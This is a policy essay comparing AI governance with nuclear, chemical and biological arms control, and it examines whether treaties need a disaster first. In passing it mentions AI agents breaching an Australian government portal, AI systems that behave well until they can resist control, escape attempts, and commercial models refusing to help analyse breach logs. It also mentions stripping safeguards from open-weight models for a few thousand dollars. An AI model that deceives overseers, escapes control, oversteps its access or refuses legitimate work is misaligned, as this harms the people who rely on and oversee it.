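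The START treaties reduced the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. The first allowed short-notice inspections of suspicious activity, and inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to hide a missile. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Wasil and colleagues suggest that permanent monitoring ended because it was expensive and the two countries had come to trust each other more.

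This trust did not last. The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019. Inspections under New START stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022 because of Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but neither could fully check whether the other did. New START expired in February 2026.

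In IPPNW's *Global Nobel laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), James Muller, a founder of a doctors' campaign against nuclear war, says the United States and Russia now have no arms control treaties in place. This is true of treaties that limit the size of their arsenals, but both countries still belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Part of that decline came from the end of the Cold War rather than from any treaty. Arms control inspections were most intrusive when relations between the two countries were improving, so they are weak evidence that hostile countries would accept anything similar for AI.

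### The chemical weapons convention and its inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its 193 members may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which its founders modelled on the IAEA, inspects chemical plants and watches members destroy their weapons.

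Eight members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States, the last to finish, destroyed the rest of its stockpile in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. The convention has probably achieved more than any other disarmament treaty, because inspectors saw its members eliminate an entire declared category of weapons. However, Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not joined, and inspectors could only watch members destroy stockpiles that the members had declared or the inspectors had found.

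The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach to chemicals with both peaceful and military uses may be useful for AI. The convention lists chemicals in three groups and applies the strictest rules to those with few peaceful uses. It also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not. Chlorine is not listed, because the world needs it for clean water and plastics, but gassing people with it breaks the treaty. A rule based on purpose still applies when someone invents a new chemical, but it is harder to enforce than a list because inspectors can't measure an owner's intentions.

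If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a *challenge inspection*. Inspectors can arrive at short notice, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members (31 votes) agree within 12 hours, so a few allies on the council aren't enough to block one.

In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a challenge inspection. A government that accused another and found nothing would look foolish, and it might face a challenge in return. The power to demand an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but no one can tell how much. States that want the same power over AI laboratories should expect to use it rarely and not rely on it for routine checks.

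Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile for destruction, but it continued to use chemical weapons. OPCW investigators confirmed this, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria from harsher penalties. If an AI inspectorate reported violations to the council, a permanent member could block penalties in the same way.

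### The biological convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) points out that scientists had pressed for it. Generals had little reason to object, because biological weapons act slowly, are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States had already renounced them in 1969.

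The Biological Weapons Convention has 187 members but no inspectors. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, biodefence work and unusual outbreaks, but nobody is assigned to check whether the reports are true. The convention's permanent support unit began in 2006 with three people.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it almost from the start. Its Biopreparat programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people. It produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and foreign experts argued for years about whether to believe it. The scale of the programme became clear only after two of its senior scientists defected,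 Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add verification to the treaty. A group of experts began studying methods in 1991, and by 2001 negotiators had a draft protocol with declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it that year. Its ambassador said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The US government also feared that inspectors would expose companies' trade secrets.

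The first objection was reasonable, because a weapons laboratory can be small and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker. But the United States did not offer a stronger protocol, and 25 years later the convention still has no inspectors. Supporters of the draft argued that imperfect inspections would at least have made cheating riskier. The chemical industry had similar worries about trade secrets, and American manufacturers supported the chemical convention after helping work out how inspectors would behave in their plants. AI companies could do the same, and would have more influence over the design if they started early.

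### Scientists' own restraint at Asilomar

Researchers have sometimes limited dangerous work without waiting for governments. In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might spread disease. Scientists largely observed the pause.

In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need stricter containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would not attempt the most dangerous ones. The main American funder of medical research turned the rules into official guidelines in 1976, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. The guidelines became looser over the following years,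 as experience suggested most of the work was safer than people had feared.

Asilomar is encouraging because scientists acted on a risk that had not yet hurt anyone, and relaxed the rules when the evidence improved. But conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and a delay of some months did them little harm. The meeting also left biological weapons off its agenda, and Biopreparat used the new techniques to develop them.

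The physicist Leo Szilard had less success in 1939, when he tried to persuade other physicists to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. French scientists published anyway. Grace, in a study that Hatz reviews, judges Szilard's achievements limited or ambiguous at best. AI developers today are closer to Szilard's position than to Berg's, because they have strong rivals and no single funder who can make them stop. In 2023 thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading developer paused.

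### What made control easier or harder

The table compares the three older technologies with AI. Scarce inputs, visible facilities and few suppliers make control easier, while high military value, strong civilian demand and easy copying make it harder.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium and enriched uranium | A few specialised ingredients | Almost none | Advanced chips, for now |
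| Visible facilities | Most reactors and large enrichment plants | Large plants, which look like ordinary industry | Small laboratories | Large data centres, but not what they compute |
| Few suppliers | Yes, at first | No | No | Yes for advanced chips, less so for models |
| Military value | Very high | Limited against a well-equipped army | Limited, because the effects are hard to aim | High, and rising with performance |
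| Civilian demand | Moderate | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| Copying | Designs copy easily, material does not | Recipes copy easily, but someone must make the chemicals | Organisms multiply | A trained model copies completely |

Military value may explain more about how states controlled these weapons than any other row in the table. States banned chemical and biological weapons outright after many of their armed forces had decided they could do without them, but never banned nuclear weapons for the countries that valued them most. If governments come to see frontier AI as decisive in war, the nuclear record suggests that they will accept limits on its spread and on some of its uses before they give it up.

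Advanced chips are the best candidate for a scarce input. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates their design. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on compute, acknowledge the limits of comparing chips with uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium.

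Countries already coordinate some export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group founded in 1996. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each applies the lists in its own way. All members must consent to every decision, and Russia has used this rule to block updates since its invasion of Ukraine. Other members have had to coordinate new controls outside the group. An agreement on chips could avoid this problem by letting a majority update the list, but some countries might then refuse to join.

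The greatest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a finished AI model is much easier to copy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American bomb before its first test in July 1945. The Y-12 National Security Complex, which made uranium for the bomb, considers his information a key factor in Soviet progress. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build a weapon, which took until 1949, whereas a spy who stole the parameters of a frontier model would have the model that day.

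Biological weapons are a closer comparison for AI models, because a thief can grow a large stock of a pathogen from one stolen vial. But a thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and many more to run thousands of copies at once. Controls on chips could therefore limit how widely a country uses a stolen model. They would do much less against a small group that needed only one copy.

Rendall and colleagues note that assessments of what AI systems can do are also often inaccurate. Two countries could comply with the same agreement and still disagree about which was ahead.

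### The nuclear analogy and its critics

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the first attempts to govern a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Many propose something like the IAEA for AI, but most of the studies that examine the idea emphasise its limits. Software changes quickly and is hard to monitor, private companies do most of the development, and no event has yet convinced the world of AI's danger as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

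Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison provides concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings, such as Ord's argument that developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build very powerful AI. Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos, so a leading AI developer should expect to have close rivals and little time to spare. The comparison also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international ownership of the world's uranium.

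This is a good answer to critics who reject the analogy merely because the technologies differ, but it is less convincing as evidence that the analogy has improved anyone's thinking. Hatz included only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, so writers who tried the comparison and found it useless were less likely to appear in the sample.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives three reasons to drop the nuclear approach. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A few countries also can't reliably withhold any input AI needs, since smugglers have already taken many advanced chips to China and Chinese firms may learn to make their own. Finally, AI's strategic value increases gradually with its quality, so a second-rate model is only somewhat less useful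 than a first-rate one, whereas even an old, crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position.

The commentary argues persuasively that chip controls are limited and will probably slow the spread of AI rather than stop it. But the nuclear system has survived for decades with imperfect control over its own scarce input, weapons-grade uranium. Uranium ore is fairly common, and the hard part is enriching it, an industrial skill that spread despite the controls. A Pakistani scientist, A. Q. Khan, sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

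Gradual value also gives some reason for hope. A country that cheats gains less, so its rivals can tolerate weaker inspections, as in the less decisive races that Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled. Superintelligence might change this, but according to the commentary that idea is unproven.

The commentary favors bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. That model works where countries gain by following the same rules. An airline has a reason to meet the standards because it wants its planes to be accepted at foreign airports, but a military secretly training a cyberweapon has no such reason. Aviation may therefore be the better model for reporting accidents and testing commercial products, while arms control may be the better model for limits that someone would gain by breaking.

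Röhrlich warns against simple comparisons between nuclear technology and AI, in either direction. Most disputes about the spread of nuclear weapons were about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it. Critics often argue that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI does not, but the lack of an obvious line in AI today does not show that governments could never agree on one.

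### Whether the choice of precedent decides the answer

People who compare AI with earlier technologies tend to pick the comparison that supports the policy they want. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign to prohibit the most dangerous uses of AI, cites the bans on biological weapons and human cloning. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, want global governance and cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. (Üzümcü used to head the OPCW.) The AI Frontiers commentary proposes standards for ordinary products and cites aviation and telecommunications. Each precedent is real, but accepting one as the right comparison largely settles which policy to support.

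Fujimoto and Benz say they use nuclear arms control as their only comparison because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on verification, AI researchers already know its concepts, and several comparisons would have fragmented their argument. These are good reasons for a short paper but weaker ones for a government, which can produce a longer analysis that covers more cases.

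*AI is Like…*, a review by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), lists 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy influenced internet and AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) shows how analogies divide the current debate. People who think AI is overhyped compare it with cryptocurrencies and with earlier periods of disappointment in AI. Those who consider it a normal technology compare it with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. The federation advises policymakers to ask which historical cases a proposal depends on and what evidence would count against it.

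Another check is whether a proposal still looks sensible when the precedent changes. Protection for insiders who report secret work does well. An opposition group exposed the hidden programme in Iran, which had inspectors, and defectors exposed the one in the Soviet Union, which had none. A plan that depends entirely on controlling one scarce input looks promising when judged against plutonium but nearly hopeless when judged against anthrax, so its supporters need to show that chips will stay scarce for as long as the plan requires.

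## Whether agreement comes only after a catastrophe

States have reached serious agreements without a catastrophe and have failed to reach them after one, although a disaster has sometimes sped up an agreement that was already partly prepared. Many people who follow AI expect governments to restrain it only after it has caused a disaster, and they often don't distinguish the claim that a catastrophe is necessary for a serious agreement from the claim that it is sufficient.

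### Who expects the disaster to come first

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work underlying today's AI, is probably the best-known person to make the argument. In a Guardian interview published on 3 November 2026, he compared the Hugging Face breach to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He predicted that AI's Chernobyl would follow that year or the next, as an attack that blacks out a power grid or a failure that paralyses the financial system for a week. According to Clubic's *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?*, he thinks the world could recover from this, and hopes it would wake up leaders other than Trump.

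Axios reported on 9 October, in a story reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic event. Many insiders expected one within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack. They thought new regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI replied that it runs such exercises but does not treat the scenarios as inevitable, a response that NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* also reported.

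The case for their view is a strong one. Restraint costs particular companies and countries money and power now, while the benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, which nobody can see. Expert warnings are easy to dispute. A catastrophe is much harder to dispute, and every government would see it at the same time. In the example of two rivals who choose to be careful or fast, both hurry if each expects a disaster to cost it 100. If a real disaster raised both estimates to 300, each would prefer to be careful as long as the other was. Each would also know that its rival had watched the same event. (In Tan's model the cost of a disaster cancels out, so a shock like this would change nothing unless the rivals could also agree to wait.)

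Hinton's position is milder than the headlines suggest. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports only that a major incident might force governments to pay closer attention, which is much less than signing a treaty. He also thinks people might still manage the risks with a big effort, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*. The insiders were talking about American legislation, and they spoke before the midterm elections changed Congress.

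### How disasters change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of the policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on several years of interviews with people in and around the US government. He described three streams that mostly run separately. Problems gain attention when events or statistics bring them up, and later lose it. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. Politics shifts with elections and the public mood. When the streams meet, a window opens, and people Kingdon called *policy entrepreneurs* have to push a proposal through before it closes.

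A disaster supplies only the problem that an agreement would address. Kingdon thought that disasters seldom put a subject on the agenda by themselves, and usually had their effect by confirming a worry people already had.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied *focusing events* in American politics. These are sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at nearly the same time. An organised community of scientists and engineers had proposals for reducing earthquake damage, so an earthquake tended to start a debate about prevention. Hurricanes had few such advocates, and Congress mostly discussed relief. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year, and could act that quickly because it had already debated the bill for so long.

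Birkland's definition leaves out harm that builds up gradually, as some AI harm may. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, who said the group had used AI since 2023 to make bombs deadlier and learn from failed attacks. This could kill a great many people over the years without AI ever becoming the main news story.

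Kingdon and Birkland both studied policymaking in a single country. A treaty is harder to achieve than a domestic policy change because the policy window has to be open in several countries at once, and an election that opens it in one country may close it in another.

### What three reactor accidents led to

The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. A presidential commission found serious failings, and the government tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. Nuclear authorities in other countries made similar changes, and in 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency began reviewing safety at plants whose governments asked for it. But the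 accident led to no treaty. The harm had stayed in the United States, and each country could change its own rules.

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two binding conventions. One requires a state to warn others about an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The other covers how states ask for help and give it.

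Five months is very fast for a treaty, but the negotiators could build on voluntary guidelines that the agency's experts had written on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency, so it didn't have to attend a conference that its rivals had called. The conventions also required fairly little of members. They set no safety standards for reactors, and the duty to warn doesn't cover accidents with nuclear weapons. A binding convention on reactor safety came only in 1994, and it relies mainly on members reviewing one another's reports.

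In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, yet that September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland then tried to amend the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety so that countries would have to upgrade older plants, but in 2015 the convention's members settled for a declaration. This was probably because the cheap measures were already in place, the remaining ones would have cost the owners of old reactors a lot of money, and most of the fallout had landed in Japan or the sea.

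### The ozone hole and the pandemic

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for about a decade, but the UN's environment programme kept governments talking. In March 1985 they signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but no cuts in the use of these gases.

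Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the first binding cuts in Montreal in September 1987. By then DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported international limits and expected to sell substitutes, and the Reagan administration had come to favor a strong treaty. The Montreal Protocol began with partial cuts that its members later tightened, and they have now phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

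The framework treaty to protect the ozone layer came before scientists reported the ozone hole, although the hole is often cited as the warning that produced a treaty. The hole added urgency, but scientists hadn't yet proved its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so agreement did not require complete certainty.

The size of a disaster does not alone determine how quickly countries reach an agreement. COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted nearly every country, but members of the World Health Organization decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement only in December 2021, almost two years into the pandemic, and adopted it in May 2025. The United States stayed out. The agreement gives the organisation no power to force a country to act, and it left the details of sharing samples of dangerous pathogens to a later annex. Scientists had cooperated well on vaccines, but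 wealthy governments bought most of the early doses, and the dispute over whether the virus came from a laboratory worsened relations between the United States and China.

### Five conditions that seem to matter

Five things help to explain why some of these events led to agreement and others did not.

| Event | Existing institution | Clear cause | Serious harm across borders | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Result |
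|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Only at home | For national rules | Reforms in the US and abroad, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Likely, not proven | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Yes | Binding cuts in two years |
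| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Treaty after five years, without the US |

The table's close fit to the five cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conditions come from those same cases. It is also easy to decide afterwards that politics was "aligned" wherever governments agreed.

A case from outside the table is a slightly better test. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. The following February the American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military, which denied it. The harm had crossed borders, the cause was fairly clear, and the UN already had a group of experts on how states should behave in cyberspace, though that group had failed to agree on a report in the same month as the attack. No treaty limiting cyberattacks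 between states followed. Russia did not want one that restrained its own military, and other powers valued their cyber weapons too.

Aligned politics is probably the hardest condition to do without, but it is also the one that outsiders can do least to prepare.

### Treaties that came without a disaster

Anyone who studies how disasters produce treaties will tend to start with disasters that did. A fairer comparison needs the other combinations as well.

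| | Binding agreement | No binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster or alarming event beforehand | Chernobyl conventions, Montreal Protocol, pandemic agreement | Three Mile Island, Fukushima, NotPetya |
| No such event beforehand | Antarctic Treaty (1959), Outer Space Treaty (1967), Vienna ozone convention (1985) | Autonomous weapons, on the UN's agenda since 2014 |

The table includes agreements reached without a catastrophe (bottom left) and catastrophes that didn't lead to agreement (top right). It can't show how much a catastrophe raises the chance of agreement, because nobody has a full list of cases for any box. The bottom-right list is the least complete, because it should contain every technology that governments might have regulated together and didn't.

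The treaties in the bottom-left box are real but not very demanding. Twelve countries, including both superpowers, agreed in 1959 to keep military bases and weapons tests out of Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither superpower gave up anything it badly wanted, just as most generals could do without biological weapons in 1972. The space treaty also came only five years after the Cuban missile crisis, so its negotiators had recently lived through a nuclear scare.

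This suggests that the catastrophe-first argument leaves out timing. It is easier to rule out a use of a technology before armies and companies depend on it. There may still be time to do that for some uses of AI, such as giving a system control over nuclear launch, but a great deal of money and military planning already depends on AI in general.

### How the incidents of 2026 measure up

The clearest difference between AI today and nuclear power at the time of Chernobyl is in international institutions. When the reactor exploded, the International Atomic Energy Agency was 29 years old and both superpowers belonged to it. The UN's scientific panel on AI was created in 2025 and cannot inspect anyone, and the network of AI security institutes does not include China.

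Finding the cause of an AI incident takes work even when the evidence is good. To reconstruct the July breach, Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused to help because the records contained real attack code, so they completed the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). Even then, they couldn't tell whose agents had carried out the breach until OpenAI came forward.

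Responsibility can be even harder to assign when AI is misused. In a recent attack on South Korean financial firms, a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it, Ya Libnan reports. A government could blame the hacker, either developer or China.

The incidents crossed borders, since OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal and used a German wiki. But the agents hurt nobody and took fairly little. In this respect Hinton's comparison with Three Mile Island is apt. That accident led many countries to improve their safety practices but produced no treaty.

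The US government rejects global regulation, though Trump has spoken of joint guardrails with China. Work on solutions is further along than the politics. Besides the Paris Call, Finland and 32 other countries have approved a plan for compulsory independent testing of frontier models, according to Clubic. Nobody is sure which measures would work, so Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts about the options in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. AI also has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, a safer product that would let the leading companies earn as much as before.

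With so many conditions missing or half met, the result was roughly as modest as one would expect. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel about two months after the breach became public. Like the first Chernobyl convention, it covers warnings and sets no limits. The breach was not the only cause, since the two presidents had already discussed a dialogue in May.

### What the public and researchers already want

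American polls suggest that public demand for AI regulation already exists without a disaster. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based AI experts in 2024. Among the public, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, as did 56% of the experts.

In Gallup's 2025 survey of 3,128 adults, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In a poll of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned the same year, 64% thought either that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. The institute campaigns on this issue.

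Pollsters ask about treaties less often. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave several thousand registered voters a short briefing and arguments on both sides. More than seven in ten, including majorities in both parties, wanted the United States to work towards an international agency that would regulate large AI projects.

These results are consistent enough to take seriously, but they measure agreement, not how much people care. A voter can favour AI rules and still choose a candidate based on food prices. None of the questions asked whether people would accept falling behind China, the drawback American officials talk about most. The results also don't cover public opinion in China.

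Surveys of researchers are mostly about risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, about 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. In a 2026 study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 12%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That estimate doesn't show that these researchers support a treaty, since someone could accept it and still think a treaty unworkable.

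A disaster, then, would mostly strengthen a preference that voters already hold. Politicians can safely ignore that preference now, but after a disaster they could lose their seats for ignoring it.

### How a disaster could make things worse

People might draw the wrong lesson from a catastrophe. A blackout caused by an escaped AI agent could look like a foreign attack for days, and the first response would then be retaliation. Even when the facts are clear, people can treat an event as a more familiar kind of incident. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Most people probably remember it as a bombing rather than an AI incident.

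Warnings can also lose their effect when they are repeated. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that each AI escape attempt will be slightly more capable and slightly less newsworthy than the last, until one succeeds. The events of 2026 are partial evidence against this. The Hugging Face breach led to a lawsuit, a Senate probe and questions from Brussels, and interest had not obviously faded by November. But all of that happened within months, and interest may take longer to fade.

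A disaster could also speed up the race. An attack that shut down a country's banks would show how powerful such a weapon is, and some governments would want one. Hiroshima is the obvious precedent. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up work on the Soviet bomb. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed the next year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty wasn't opened for signature until 1968, 23 years after the bombing.

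A law passed soon after a catastrophe may also be a bad one. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. When a crisis creates an opening for new laws, people who already have a draft have an advantage. After an AI disaster, those people could be safety researchers, but they could equally be the companies, which Axios reports are already educating members of Congress. Current proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory kill switch, which has support in both parties, although experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system.

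PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, warns that hysteria after an incident could set AI back a decade. It also argues that stopping development would do no good, because anyone can download open-weight models nearly as powerful as the leading ones. A ban would miss the copies already in circulation, but that is no reason to release more capable ones. A Democratic aide told Axios that Washington can unite in a crisis, as it did over COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crash. PJ Media replies, more persuasively, that politics has become far more bitter since then.

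The most serious objection is that the first real catastrophe may be too large to learn from. The Progressive (2026) points out that an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, might not become obvious in time. Nearly all the AI experts whom Axios asked about their worst fear named a pathogen that spreads too silently and quickly for anyone to stop, though Axios calls this plausible but not likely. A system that people could no longer control might also give no useful warning, if it behaved well until it could resist them. So the catastrophe-first view works best for cyberattacks and financial failures, from which a society can recover, and worst for the dangers that most need an agreement.

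### Harvard's pre-mortem, and preparing before the event

A *pre-mortem* is a planning exercise in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center used this method in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It sets out two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

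The researchers count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from existing frontier AI laws. NotPetya caused about ten times that much damage, but it wasn't AI-enabled terrorism. The July breach wasn't terrorism either, and it fell far short of both thresholds. A blackout that an AI agent caused by accident wouldn't be terrorism, so the study covers only some of the events Hinton and the industry insiders have in mind. According to Homeland Security News Wire, known terrorist uses of AI had not caused mass casualties by December 2026.

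Stephen Casper, one of the study's researchers and a critic of waiting for evidence before regulating, explained its reasoning in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so he thought one might match the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. Retraining an open model to remove its safeguards or sharpen a harmful skill costs a few thousand dollars at most. An attacker may not need to do that, since Casper says a search on Hugging Face finds about 15,000 models already "uncensored".

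Casper thinks that a major incident will happen eventually, and that the risk will be credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. He says he is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less open research. His forecast about the type of model is more useful because it is specific enough that an investigation could show it to be wrong.

For closed models, Casper mostly recommends using every layer of protection that already exists, from filtered training data to monitoring. One of these layers, training a model to resist attempts to get around its refusals, takes over a million hours of chip time at the highest standard. He also wants developers to accept that making a model as useful as possible makes it more dangerous, and to limit its abilities accordingly. He considers these measures together strong but not perfect. He offers far less for open-weight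 models, though he expects much of the danger to come from them.

The study is also meant to prepare for the debate that would follow an attack. Casper hopes it will either help prevent the first attack or make the discussion afterwards better informed, so that there isn't a second or a third. Investigators could use the published predictions to check which choices by which actors had made the attack possible, instead of starting from the most convenient explanation. This would help with two of the five conditions, a clear cause and a ready solution, but would do nothing to align the United States and China.

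Other preparations are less dramatic. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites research by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggesting that governments are not ready for a major AI incident. The paper proposes that companies share their analyses of what could go wrong so that officials can write and rehearse response plans. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the US government to have insurers estimate the cost of severe AI disasters, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. An estimate would frighten people less than a blackout would, but leaders choose between care and speed according to what they think a disaster would cost them, so an insurer's figure could start to change their minds without a disaster.

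## What forms of worldwide coordination have been proposed

Proposals for worldwide coordination on AI range from warning other countries about accidents to stopping the development of superintelligence everywhere. The best choice depends partly on the risk. A few countries could do a lot to prevent loss of control over the most capable systems, while limiting the misuse of open-weight models would need help from almost every country. Governments could also combine several proposals, starting with the least demanding.

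### Incident notification

Under a notification agreement, a country that learns of a serious AI incident must tell the other countries it could affect. The hard part is deciding what counts as serious. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) proposes eight criteria that sort incidents into three groups. Some need a coordinated international response ("escalate"), some need only shared information or technical help ("alert"), and the rest need nothing from other countries ("discard").

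Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation, even before anyone is hurt: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's parameters leak, or a developer loses control of a system. The idea comes from public health, where countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Most triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require actual harm. Requiring harm works poorly for weapons, because a developer may see its model help a weapon-maker but won't see what that person builds afterwards.

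Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten incidents. Applying them led to escalation in five cases, an alert in two and no action in three. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well for harm that builds up slowly across many users. The test was limited because it covered only ten cases, which the researchers chose and judged themselves. The main weakness of any notification system is that developers usually see the first signs of trouble and have the least reason to report them.

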